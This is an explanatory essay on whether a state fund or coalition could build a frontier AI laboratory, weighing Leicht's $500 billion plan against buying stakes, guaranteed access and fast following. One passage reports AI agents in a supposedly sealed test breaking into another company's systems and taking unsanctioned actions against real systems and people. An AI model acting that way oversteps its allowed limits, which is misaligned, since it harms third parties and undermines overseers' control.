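# Could a state-backed investor buy its way to the frontier of AI, and would leading bring global dominance?

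## What the question asks

Frontier AI models are the best general-purpose AI systems at a given time, such as the ones behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The handful of companies that build them spend billions of dollars a year on computing alone. Some governments own investment funds that could afford that much. Could one of these governments use such a fund, or its own budget, to pay for a program that builds AI as good as the best in the world? And would the country that leads in AI gain lasting power over the others?

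Whether a state-backed investor could buy its way to the frontier and whether leading would bring global dominance are separate questions, and what makes the frontier easier to reach also makes a lead harder to keep. A latecomer's best hope of catching up is diffusion, the spread of a technology, or of the knowledge behind it, from the leader to everyone else. Methods leak, staff change jobs, and a rival can train its own model on the outputs of a better one, a technique called distillation. But if the latecomer took the lead, others could catch up with it in the same ways. If leads instead compound, because whoever is ahead uses AI to get further ahead, then a lead is worth a great deal, but a latecomer may never get one.

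Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers the same problem from the leader's side. It argues that economic growth could feed on itself until one country produces nearly everything. The one objection its author finds fairly convincing is that laggards might keep up by copying what the leader worked hard to develop. The essay tentatively concludes that the leading country (the United States or China) likely could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop the copying. A state-backed newcomer would need know-how to flow freely while it was catching up and to stop flowing once it reached the frontier. That could happen, for instance if companies and governments guard their work more closely as the stakes rise, but the newcomer would have to be lucky with the timing.

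### Whose money

A sovereign wealth fund is an investment fund that a state owns and usually finances from oil revenue, trade surpluses or budget transfers. The funds wrote the official definition themselves, through an International Working Group with the International Monetary Fund as its secretariat. The group's *Santiago Principles* (2008) define sovereign wealth funds as special-purpose investment funds owned by the general government. IFSWF's *What is a Sovereign Wealth Fund?*, a guide from the funds' international forum, reduces the definition to government ownership, at least some investment in foreign financial assets, and financial objectives. The definition excludes central bank reserves. It also excludes public pension funds, because their money ultimately belongs to the policy holders.

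The funds inside that boundary have little in common. Some save oil money for decades, while others top up the budget when commodity prices fall. Since the global financial crisis, many states have also set up strategic funds that serve domestic economic policy. Rozanov, who set out to define "sovereign wealth fund" in 2005, held that there is no typical one.

Governments have other sources of money too. A treasury spends taxes and borrowed money and need not expect any of it back. A development bank lends to projects the government wants, often on easier terms than a commercial bank would. A state-owned company makes or sells something and has its own staff, plant and debts. The term "state-backed investor" covers any public body that puts money into a venture, whether a fund, a development bank, a treasury or a state holding company (which owns stakes in firms on the government's behalf).

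The difference matters for AI because a fund that keeps to financial objectives ought to turn down a laboratory that makes strategic sense but loses money, while a treasury can pay for it the way it pays for fighter aircraft. Under the Santiago Principles, quoted in the World Bank book *Strategic Investment Funds*, a fund should coordinate closely with the fiscal and monetary authorities when its activities have significant direct effects on the domestic economy. A frontier program at home, with its power stations and data centres, could well have such effects. In countries where the same few people control both the fund and the budget, the two are probably hard to separate.

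### What the money could buy

The simplest approach is to buy shares in an existing laboratory, as GIC, a sovereign wealth fund of Singapore, has done. Chong reports in *‘IPO and beyond’: GIC to stay invested in Anthropic following Nasdaq debut* that GIC put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three funding rounds in less than a year. When Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, at a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, GIC's stake was worth about $15 billion, or roughly one per cent of the company. A holding of that size brings profit and perhaps a hearing from management, but not possession of the model or a say over who may use it. Some shares do not even carry a vote. Financial Express' *Anthropic $1.4 trillion IPO* (2026) reports that seven technology companies agreed to buy $26 billion of non-voting stock alongside the listing.

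A state can also build data centres for other people's AI laboratories. This is capital expenditure (capex), or spending on lasting assets. The state gets buildings, power lines, a tenant who pays rent, and possibly some compute of its own (the processing capacity used to train and run AI models), but the tenant keeps the model. Chong reports that GIC has also supported Anthropic's infrastructure needs, which is at least a step in this direction.

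The question is about a much bigger undertaking, in which a state builds its own frontier laboratory. The state would hire the researchers, secure the chips, own the finished model and decide who gets to use it.

The popular phrase "sovereign AI" can mean either controlling how models are used or training new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) separate the two in *Sovereign by necessity?*, written after a US order of June 2026 had cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. They argue that most states can control where models run, on what data and under what rules. Open-weight models help because their developers publish the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model), so anyone with enough hardware can run them. But they consider training new models at the leaders' pace out of reach for states that start with little or nothing. Whether that is true of the richest of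 those states is disputed. A state could also aim to be a fast follower, a developer that stays a few months behind the frontier at lower cost.

### From chips to a working model

Building a frontier model takes very large numbers of specialised chips, in data centres whose demand for electricity can rival a city's. Researchers gather text, code and images, then run many small experiments to find out which designs and mixtures of data work, because a mistake in the full-sized run is expensive. In that run, called pre-training, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make the right word slightly more likely. Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Engineers track progress by the "loss", which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model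 gave to the actual next word. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter on the industry, compares it to a guessing game in which a lower score means fewer surprises. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a good assistant, so the company trains it further. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks and the training procedure rewards success. Alignment is the work of getting the model to do what its makers and users intend. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post for its September 2026 flagship model, credits the result to years of research on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment. Finally, the company runs the model for its users, which requires chips for as long as people use it.

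### Who is at the frontier in late 2026

In November 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI released new top models within ten days. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to the 9th, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon to the 10th, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to the 17th and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to the 18th.

Which company came out ahead depends on the measure. The research institute Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*, on which the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI are level at about 174, according to Parekh. On another index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 scored 65 and was ahead of Gemini 4 Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. But it leads only at its most expensive setting. At the next setting down, the leaders all tie at 62, according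 to the blogger thezvi's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on its own test of work in fields such as chip design and finance. In the week before that model came out, two Google models led in blind voting by ordinary users on the Arena website, with Meta third and Anthropic fourth, according to *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

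So it is not worth arguing about which company holds the top spot. The leaders' nationality is clearer, since every company in the last paragraph that makes a leading model is American. The incumbents are chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Google's place is the least settled. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that its best model scored 166 on Epoch's scale in October and described that as the closest Google had come to the frontier since February.

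China is next, with its best models about 40 points behind the leader in the Arena vote. Under the usual Elo formula, users would prefer the leader about 56 times in 100, which is a small gap. But such votes reflect taste more than ability, as IT之家 itself cautions. Cybersecurity tests suggest a wider gap. Mantell and Stewart report that the best open-weight model scores about the same as the top closed models of six to seven months earlier, and Chinese companies now lead in releasing open-weight models. On this evidence, China's developers are following the leader closely but have not caught up.

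No other country comes close to the United States and China, which control about 90 per cent of the computing power for developing and running frontier systems, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The other economically important countries are middle powers, meaning states with no frontier developer at home. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) counts a developer as frontier if it has trained a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a threshold taken from Californian law. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere both fall below it on estimated compute. The threshold is generous, because a model can exceed it and still be well short of the best.

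All these rankings cover models that outsiders can test, so a newcomer that matched the best model on general sale would still be behind the real frontier. Anthropic sells Claude Mythos 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, only to organisations it has vetted. OpenAI has a model that it has not released. Parekh reads that model's loss off OpenAI's own chart as about 0.73, compared with 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra.

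### What "dominance" could mean

The mildest version of dominance is a commercial lead, in which one country's companies sell the best AI and take most of the profit. The United States arguably has this now. Parekh puts Anthropic's annualized revenue at $81 billion and OpenAI's at close to $70 billion. Other countries still govern themselves much as before.

A larger share of world output is a bigger prize. Forethought puts the United States' share today at about 25 per cent. At 35 per cent, the country would be richer and others would find it harder to refuse, but it could not simply give them orders. Forethought's extreme case, in which the leader ends up with more than 99 per cent, is very different. The American research institute RAND describes an outcome between these two, a "decisive economic advantage", in which the lead reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the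 balance.

Military superiority means being able to beat any rival in a war. It does not require a giant economy, and it can fade. A superior army may still be unable to govern the people it defeats or to risk their retaliation. A decisive strategic advantage goes further. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term, and Forethought quotes his 2014 definition, in which an actor has "technological and other advantages sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The actor need not use the advantage or get it from weapons. Forethought argues that a country might gain it through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm.

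Any of these could start from a first-mover advantage, a lead gained by arriving first that may not last. They differ in how capable the AI must be. Today's AI can produce a commercial lead. The claims about 99 per cent of world output assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and Forethought's version adds physical labour. AGI has not arrived. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its staff's work, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch AI would expect of an employee.

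### Two kinds of risk

A frontier program is high-risk in two senses. The first is that the investor may lose its money. Even Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion in its listing, faces doubts about whether its growth can keep up with its costs. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026) reports that the company spent nearly $9 billion on computing capacity and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, almost four times as much as a year earlier. It also reports another $5 billion of computing costs in the third quarter, which reduced the revenue from each dollar of capacity. Anthropic had $17 billion of revenue that quarter to set against its costs, while a new state laboratory would start with none.

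The other risk is that the owner does not control the AI it has paid for. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The models were running with reduced safeguards in a test environment that OpenAI believed was sealed. The same month, Britain's AI Security Institute published its own count of unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems and people. Schwab and colleagues give that count as nineteen events across ten evaluation runs. Woodward and Rogoyski object to press claims that the OpenAI models had "gone rogue". They think the models followed instructions to find complex paths through a computer system, and the humans failed to enforce any boundaries.

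That may be the better diagnosis, but it should not much reassure a state thinking of building such a system, because a laboratory with more money than experience is a likely place for that sort of failure. A state that owns a laboratory also takes on more than the financial risk of a shareholder, because it is responsible for what the laboratory's models do to other people.

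## The case for a full-scale state program

### Why a state might want to own the model

In June 2026, the US government cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models. According to Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, an essay written in the days after the order, the administration was worried about cybersecurity at home and was not trying to hurt its allies. It used export controls, the rules by which a state forbids or licenses sales to foreigners, because they were the strongest measure available at short notice. Leicht, who writes on AI policy, sees the episode as a sign of how little the allies count.

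Leicht's argument for a state-owned frontier laboratory has two premises. The first is that the best systems are so superior to the rest that their owners gain a decisive economic and military advantage. The second is that no ally can rely on access to the American ones, because a volatile president controls that access and neither Congress nor commercial interest restrains him. If both are true, a country without a frontier system is at the mercy of those who own one. Leicht concludes that any reasonable government would then want its own, however high the cost.

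Similar reasoning predates the June order. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) describe a choice between dependency and weakness. A state that adopts American or Chinese AI risks data theft, worse terms of trade and sudden loss of service, while one that holds back to avoid these risks falls behind in productivity and military strength. The memo's 29 authors include the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

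European leaders now accept much of the worry about access. In a June 2026 report quoted in AP's *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), the European Commission warned that dependence on foreign cloud and AI providers puts the continuity of services at risk. In December its president, Ursula von der Leyen, complained that the United States and China had both restricted access to advanced technology over the past year, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). The claim that the frontier is decisive is much harder to check, because it is mostly about systems that do not exist yet.

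Leicht doubts both premises. Fast followers may be good enough, the United States may prove more reliable than it looks, or today's methods may stall and let other approaches catch up. He thinks the evidence is moving towards the worst case, but he still offers the essay to some readers as a plan and to others as a reductio ad absurdum, showing that the idea fails once someone spells out what it requires. He writes of his own proposal that "in the real world, none of this will happen." For now, he wants governments to negotiate access, attract American investment and get good at using other people's models.

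The most detailed case for the program comes from someone who does not expect any government to attempt it. His account is more credible because he has little reason to make the project look easy, though a writer who half intends a reductio has some reason to make it look hard.

### A company with governments behind it

Leicht's plan starts with a coalition because he thinks no single country could do this. The likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would keep a place open for Britain, Japan and South Korea, which could contribute talent or chip industries but which he expects to stay close to the United States. His main fear is that a member will defect, since the United States could offer it large data centres and an exemption from export controls, and it might well accept. He would therefore have members commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in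 advance, in a form they could not take back if they defected.

The laboratory would be organised like a private company, with a small, powerful group of founders chosen for their research judgement and their ability to build large organisations fast. Leicht argues that no other structure has produced a frontier model. The laboratory would absorb teams from existing firms such as France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere but drop their brands and management, because top researchers think those firms have already failed to reach the frontier.

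Each government would deal with the company through a "project czar", a senior politician of roughly ministerial rank who believes in the project and has a staff of policy specialists. The czars would tell the company when it was about to do something their governments could not accept, and tell their governments when they were hindering the company. The czars would have no part in the technical work, which Leicht wants to protect from bureaucracy.

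Leicht's model is Airbus, the aircraft maker that European governments backed jointly. He guesses the budget at $500 billion over four years. Treasuries would carry most of the early risk and hold the shares, so the public would own what it paid for. They could sell some shares if the company succeeded. Members could not withdraw their stakes early, which would give them another reason to stay.

Finally, the coalition would guarantee a first market for the company's models among its governments and private firms with high security needs. Leicht also considers protectionist measures to push other businesses towards the models even when American ones are available. He admits this would be a disaster if the models were worse, since a whole economy would have to work with inferior tools. He expects the subsidies to continue for some time after the company reaches the frontier, because the American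 laboratories fund their next models from revenue that a newcomer would not have.

Leicht suspects that if all went well, the company could have a rough model, a few months behind the frontier, within months of its first data centres opening, and a frontier model about two years after launch. He gives no calculation for either date.

### Why a half-funded version may be worthless

Leicht argues against attempting something similar for a tenth of the money, because a cheaper program would produce a fast follower, which solves the wrong problem. If the United States withholds its best systems from other countries and those systems are decisive, a model some way behind them offers no protection. That model would also be harder to build, because nobody outside can study or imitate a system they cannot use, and the gap would grow because the leaders would have better AI agents writing their code.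 If the United States does not withhold its systems, it is cheaper to import them and spend the money on using them well.

This argument only works if the world ends up at one of the two extremes. Washington might instead withdraw access for a few months, or from some countries, or only for the most dangerous capabilities. In any of those cases, a domestic model half a year behind would be worth having, at least as a reserve supply. Leicht concedes that followers weaken the American developers' leverage and are useful where the very best model is not needed. He would encourage them through ordinary economic policy, but not as an answer to the emergency he describes.

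Leicht's all-or-nothing view also makes his own project a much worse bet. If the coalition had, for illustration, a one-in-five chance of reaching the frontier, it would be spending $500 billion for a 20 per cent chance of safety and an 80 per cent chance of ending up with data centres and a model he considers strategically useless. His premises justify the project "however high the costs" only if the odds are decent, and he never estimates them.

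Abecassis and colleagues say the investment is not all-or-nothing, because even a partnership that fell short of the frontier would bring researchers home, produce good datasets and teach governments to use AI. But they also say that only frontier-competitive systems would reduce the vulnerabilities their proposal is meant to address, so on security they agree with Leicht. The other benefits may well justify a research budget, but they seem unlikely to justify hundreds of billions of dollars.

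### What the middle powers could pool

Abecassis and colleagues are more confident than Leicht that a coalition could succeed, and they think it could do so without matching American spending. They argue that training costs a huge amount however many people later use the model, so countries that share the cost can afford a model none of them could build alone. The countries would also share the cost of cleaning and labelling data, and add data that their governments and industries already hold.

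The memo also proposes to recruit leading researchers. Of the 100 most-cited in machine learning, 87 either come from a country other than the United States and China or now work in one, and the memo would "call home" many of them with good salaries, serious computing power and a mission. The figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it includes people who were born in countries such as Canada or France but have spent their careers in California. Citations also accumulate over decades, and frontier laboratories also need engineers who have recently trained very large models.

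Abecassis and colleagues say only that pooled computing power is likely to be enough to produce frontier models "in the next few years". They add that staying at the frontier would probably take significantly more investment. This is a large qualification, because a model that matches the best in the world will be behind a few months later. As evidence that clever design can replace spending, they cite Mistral and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. But they describe both as performing below the frontier, so the two are good evidence for fast following but rather weak evidence for the memo's claim.

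The European part of the timetable has already slipped. The memo's plan relied on five "gigafactories", data centres with more than 100,000 specialised chips each, by 2027. The EU now plans seven, with up to €10 billion of public money, but opened bidding only in July 2026. ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories* reports that decisions are due by early 2027 and construction later that year, with operations to start within 18 months, suggesting an opening in 2028 or 2029. The centres will also serve businesses, universities and public bodies, so a single laboratory could not count on exclusive use.

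The two plans also differ on method. Leicht wants to copy the approach that already works, because a cautious treasury can understand it and because he expects the incumbents, with all their computing power, to find any better approach first. Abecassis and colleagues would invest some of the money in new algorithms and in making models more reliable, where they see unmet demand from industry. Their plan is cheaper, but it would rely on a scientific breakthrough as well as good management.

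### What Europe has funded so far

The European Frontier AI Initiative, Europe's closest equivalent to such a program, began in November 2025 with the backing of France, Germany and the Commission. *Frontier AI initiative*, an endorsement by the European think tank CFG, repeats the project's original ambition to create the best-funded non-profit frontier AI initiative in the world. By January, the initiative had the support of 30 leading researchers and a launch date in late March, according to an internal document obtained by Bertuzzi (2026, *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*).

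The European Future AI Initiative launched on 2 December. It has the same initials, main sponsors and plan for a non-profit laboratory as the earlier project, so it is almost certainly that project with "frontier" removed from its name. Finland, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland have joined. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), the French presidency's press release, puts the first phase at more than €1 billion. Private partners, including the American chip maker AMD and the German firm Schwarz Digits, have pledged €800 million of that over five years. The seven countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year.

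The €800 million includes computing time and engineering help as well as cash, and the founders have not said how much cash the laboratory will receive, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. The laboratory has no director yet, and the member states still have to set up the public consortium through which they will own it. Operations should begin in the second quarter of 2027.

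€1 billion would have covered about three weeks of Anthropic's spending on computing at its rate in the first half of 2026. The 100 million hours of processor time equals about 11,400 chips running day and night for a year, while Leicht thinks a frontier project needs about 3 million chips.

Other European schemes are smaller still or narrower. SPRIND (2026), Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is dividing €125 million among ten teams meant to compete with American and Chinese laboratories over the coming decade. The Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters that covers all 24 official EU languages (Pala, *EU supports building large-scale multilingual AI model*, 2026). China's Kimi K3 is already about seven times that size. The consortium's prize is up to 2.5 per cent of the capacity of Europe's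 shared public supercomputers for one year, according to AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* (2026).

None of this shows that a full-scale program would fail, because nobody in Europe has tried one. The new laboratory will study models of the physical world, simulation and tools for science, which the press release puts under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models", and it does not claim to be chasing the leaders. Some researchers would approve. Björn Ommer of the University of Munich, quoted in taz's *Digitalgipfel der Bundesregierung*, argues that Germany will not become sovereign by chasing the largest language models and should work on physical and industrial AI. Leicht had complained in June that the Commission waters down good ideas, citing the frontier initiative as an example. If his premises are right, the December launch does nothing to protect Europe.

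### Does one rich fund need partners?

Leicht insists on a coalition because no middle power's government can pay for the project alone and no single country could withstand American pressure. Abecassis and colleagues agree about the money. They think a lone state could sustain a frontier program only by moving to something like a wartime economy, and that very few could manage it even then.

Both plans are designed for indebted democracies. The Gulf monarchies differ because their largest sovereign wealth funds each manage about a trillion dollars. A fund would have to sell investments to free up most of that money, perhaps at a bad time, and no prudent manager would put half of it into one company. But a ruler could order a fund to do it, so the claim that no single state has the means is too strong.

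A Gulf fund would also avoid much of the delay that comes with a coalition. Europe's initiative will have taken about a year and a half to go from announcement to operation, for a budget that one such fund could approve at a single meeting. A Gulf program would have no czars, no bargaining over which city gets the headquarters and no partner for Washington to lure away. The same few people often control the fund, the electricity company and the building permits. Gas and sunshine make electricity cheap in the Gulf, whereas AP reports that it can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China. Leicht worries that voters will turn against AI before the project pays off, but that is less of a risk for a monarchy. However, a program with one owner depends on that owner's continued interest and on the oil price.

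The Gulf monarchies lack AI researchers and a large home market, which are the hardest things to buy. Few leading AI researchers come from the Gulf, so an appeal to come home would reach hardly anyone, and the laboratory would have to hire nearly all its senior staff from abroad. Leicht's company could sell to the governments and industries of a whole continent, while Saudi Arabia, by far the most populous Gulf monarchy, has about 35 million people.

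American pressure is the harder problem. Leicht's coalition would include the Netherlands, home of ASML, whose machines are essential for making advanced chips, and he would use that leverage to keep American chips coming. A Gulf state has oil and capital to bargain with, but it needs the same chips and also relies on the United States for its defence.

The state could instead ask for American permission, and a friendly monarchy might get it. But a laboratory that depends on that permission is exposed to the same risk that was supposed to justify building it. Still, if Washington stopped the sale of new chips, the machines already installed would go on running and the state would keep its trained models, whereas a customer who rents a model can lose it overnight. Ownership would give the state some time before it fell behind, but it would not make the state independent.

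The remaining option is to join forces with the coalition. Leicht proposes letting outside countries invest in it in return for guaranteed access, with a lower status than members and without full voting rights. A Gulf fund could cover much of the budget shortfall on those terms. It would gain a second foreign supplier, possibly a more reliable one than the United States, but it would still have no frontier model of its own.

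## The case for stakes, bought access or following behind

No middle power has yet paid for anything like the program Leicht describes. Those with money to spend have mostly bought shares in American laboratories, built data centres for them to use, or supported models some way behind the best. Defenders of these policies think building frontier models is the worst part of the AI business for a latecomer to enter. Leicht, in *Import Imperatives*, calls it "a low-margin, winner-takes-all element of the AI stack". He points out that even the most ambitious projects elsewhere would only match the computing capacity the United States had a year earlier. He also thinks a national laboratory would fail slowly, because a government that has just funded one will keep giving it another year and may find out too late that it should have been negotiating for access.

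### Owning part of the leaders

Abu Dhabi invests through MGX, a firm barely two years old with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. Its founding partners are Mubadala, a sovereign wealth fund, and the Emirati AI company G42, according to Dina (2026), in *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*. MGX's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). By late June 2026 MGX had raised nearly $50 billion for a single fund from other sovereign wealth funds, pension funds and large institutions. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, puts MGX's paper gain at Anthropic's listing at about $20 billion.

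Qatar's sovereign wealth fund has also backed two of these companies, joining xAI's funding round in January 2026, according to Semafor's *Saudi’s HUMAIN invests $3B in Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026), and Anthropic's in February, according to Observer. Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, put $3 billion into the same xAI round.

Buying stakes has worked very well as an investment so far. MGX holds shares in three competing laboratories, so it does not have to guess which will win, whereas a state that builds its own laboratory is betting on one. MGX can also sell its shares. WAM's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s third board meeting of 2026* (2026), a report from the UAE's state news agency, mentions plans to cash in some holdings and return money to investors early. A stake in a failed state laboratory would sell for little. If AI makes a few American companies enormously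 rich, a country that owns part of them will get a share of the profits without having trained a model itself.

Humain's investment in xAI shows that a stake can be profitable while giving the investor little control. HUMAIN (2026) describes the company as a "significant minority shareholder" in xAI. In early February, SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI and converted Humain's holding into SpaceX shares, which amounted to 0.24 per cent of the company according to *Саудовцы вложат миллиарды в стартап Маска*, from the Russian-language news site haqqin.az. SpaceX listed in June at a market value of $1.78 trillion (Asharq Al-Awsat's *Gulf Investors Shape Wall Street’s Biggest-Ever IPO* (2026)). That made Humain's stake worth a little over $4 billion, more than a third above what it had paid about five months earlier.

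But even if every SpaceX share carried one vote, Humain would have 0.24 per cent of the votes. A 5 per cent stake would have cost about $89 billion at the listing price, nearly twice MGX's whole fund, and its owner could still be outvoted every time. Humain had also meant to invest in an AI laboratory, but now owns a small stake in a company that mostly launches rockets and satellites.

A state-backed investor could not buy control of Anthropic through ordinary shares, however much it spent. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* explains that one special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, leaving 49.9 per cent for all the ordinary voting shares. A fund with one per cent of those shares therefore has about half a per cent of the votes. The prospectus, quoted by Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*, warns buyers that they cannot swing a vote "regardless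 of how they vote". A separate trust chooses most of the board. A fund could not simply wait for the founders to leave, either. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which companies once favoured as a defence against hostile takeovers.

A stake may still help an investor get access. Humain and xAI have agreed to build more than 500 megawatts of data centres in Saudi Arabia and to bring xAI's Grok models into the kingdom. But they announced that deal in November 2025, two months before Humain bought its shares, so the shares cannot have secured it, though the prospect of them may have helped. An investor probably has the most bargaining power just before it pays. *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round* (Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues, October 2026) reported that Emirati funds had discussed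 providing up to $10 billion, which would be a third of the round but only about 0.7 per cent of OpenAI. A fund in that position could reasonably ask for guaranteed use of the models as a condition of investing.

The investor would not get the model weights, the trained parameters that would let it run the models without the company. It would also have no say if the US government intervened. The June order covered every foreign person, and Woodward and Rogoyski list exemptions for certain trusted partners and for Anthropic's own foreign employees, but none for shareholders. A Gulf fund that owned a tenth of the company could still have lost access.

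### Washington as a shareholder

The United States has been debating whether it too should own part of its AI laboratories. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that AI companies pay a public fund a one-off levy of 50 per cent, in shares.

According to Prospect, a British magazine, he argues that AI companies built their products on the work of the country's creators, so the public should share in the wealth. The same month, President Trump said he would meet AI executives to discuss "giving back something to the public". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has offered 5 per cent of his company to a national fund and suggested that Anthropic, Meta and Google do the same.

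About seven in ten Americans in a June survey supported making AI companies transfer half their stock to such a fund, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. The administration has also made 30 deals worth $27 billion for shares in companies such as Intel and US Steel since January 2025, and Vice President JD Vance indicated in June that the White House would support adding AI companies. But Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University, wrote at the end of July that the administration had made little progress on the fund Trump first floated in February 2025. Nobody had settled where the money would come from or who would choose the companies. In August the Sanders levy and Altman's offer were still proposals. When Anthropic listed in November, its founders and its trust held the two special shares that carry control.

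Prospect mainly warns that a government with hundreds of billions of dollars in AI shares would be reluctant to regulate the companies strictly. It suggests that Altman may consider 5 per cent a bargain if it protects OpenAI from regulation or encourages Washington to ban Chinese competitors. Foreign funds might well profit from that protection as fellow shareholders, but their percentage stakes would shrink if the companies paid a 50 per cent levy in newly issued stock.

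The American government hardly needs shares to control these companies. Half of Anthropic's ordinary voting shares would carry only about a quarter of the votes under its present rules, but the June order cut foreigners off from the company's best models even though the government owned no part of it. A foreign state, by contrast, can own much of a laboratory and still have no authority over it.

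### Buying guaranteed use

Leicht's preferred policy is to buy access to the best models on much firmer terms than an ordinary subscription. He thinks a country that settled for second-best AI could suffer badly, because companies with better systems would take its firms' customers and attackers with better systems would get through its defences. He compares this to high-frequency trading, where firms spend fortunes to be microseconds faster.

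Leicht wants governments to sign framework agreements with the main developers. These would secure models for the state and set guarantees for the contracts that private firms make. OpenAI's country partnerships are an early version, though he considers most of them too small to supply a whole economy.

Such an agreement has to deal with several kinds of bad behaviour by the seller. The mildest is overcharging, or keeping the best version for other customers. Leicht suggests that buyers stay free to switch by using data centres and software that work with more than one company's models. A seller might also run short of chips and give priority to its own training runs or its domestic customers. Buyers can protect themselves by spreading their supply across companies and countries and keeping some computing capacity at home. The worst case is a complete cut-off, for which Leicht recommends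 secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a fast follower such as Mistral that European allies would share as a fallback.

He calls a cut-off a nuclear option, because it would ruin the exporting country's credibility and its companies' business for a long time. The June order suggests that a short cut-off does the exporter much less harm. Anthropic withdrew the models after the order of 12 June and restored foreign access to the more widely used one on 1 July. Less than five months later, investors valued the company at around $1.5 trillion.

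The Gulf states hope to strengthen their position by hosting the computers. A laboratory that depends on power and buildings in Abu Dhabi has a reason to keep Abu Dhabi supplied and to argue its case in Washington. But hosting the computers does not guarantee priority access to them. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate Stargate UAE, the large computing cluster that G42 is helping to develop in Abu Dhabi, according to Observer. Varghese (2026) reports in *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* that Mistral gets priority access at a French data-centre campus in which MGX is a partner. A host would have to negotiate separately for a guaranteed share of the models' output.

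It also needs paying customers. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in September Humain was preparing a stock market listing and seeking billions in new capital, and that it could struggle to find customers.

Even a well-written guarantee would bind only the company. In June, businesses that reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did. The legal duty fell on the model's supplier, wherever the customer was, so a data centre in Riyadh would not have preserved access. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate directly with Washington for published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies, much as they do for energy and defence supplies. The UAE has already made a deal of this kind, accepting American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. Those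 are real concessions, and the buyer must still trust a government that may change its policy.

### Following behind

Woodward and Rogoyski want a state to layer several protections rather than rely on any one of these arrangements, so that if it lost access to the best model, it would still have a weaker one. An important organisation would use at least two independent suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, and keep an open-weight model in reserve. It would store the weights at home and regularly practise switching over. The state would train specialists, share larger facilities with its neighbours and keep up ordinary cyber security, which still stops most attacks.

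This costs little by the standards of the frontier. The paper's estimates are tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars for domestic computers to run models for government and critical infrastructure, a few million for each model adapted to a national language, and tens of millions a year for testing and skilled staff. Together, these could cost about a thousandth of Leicht's $500 billion. The figures are rough orders of magnitude, and the computers would serve sensitive public work, not every business in the country. Large open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's developer recommends linking at least 64 specialised chips to run it.

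Britain has already paid for much of this, including a national supercomputer, an institute that tests frontier models and a consortium building an open-weight model. British users still lost access to Anthropic's models in June, and Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the remaining problem is mainly diplomatic.

A state could go further and pay for its own follower, but the case for that is weaker while Chinese developers give away models close to the frontier. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) makes this point and recommends that middle powers share the cost of computing and large training runs, then concentrate on AI for industry, hospitals and power grids. It calls the goal modest but puts the cost of a credible effort at several hundred billion dollars over several years, including energy and chip production. That is the same order of magnitude as Leicht's moonshot, so following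 is cheap mainly when someone else trains the model.

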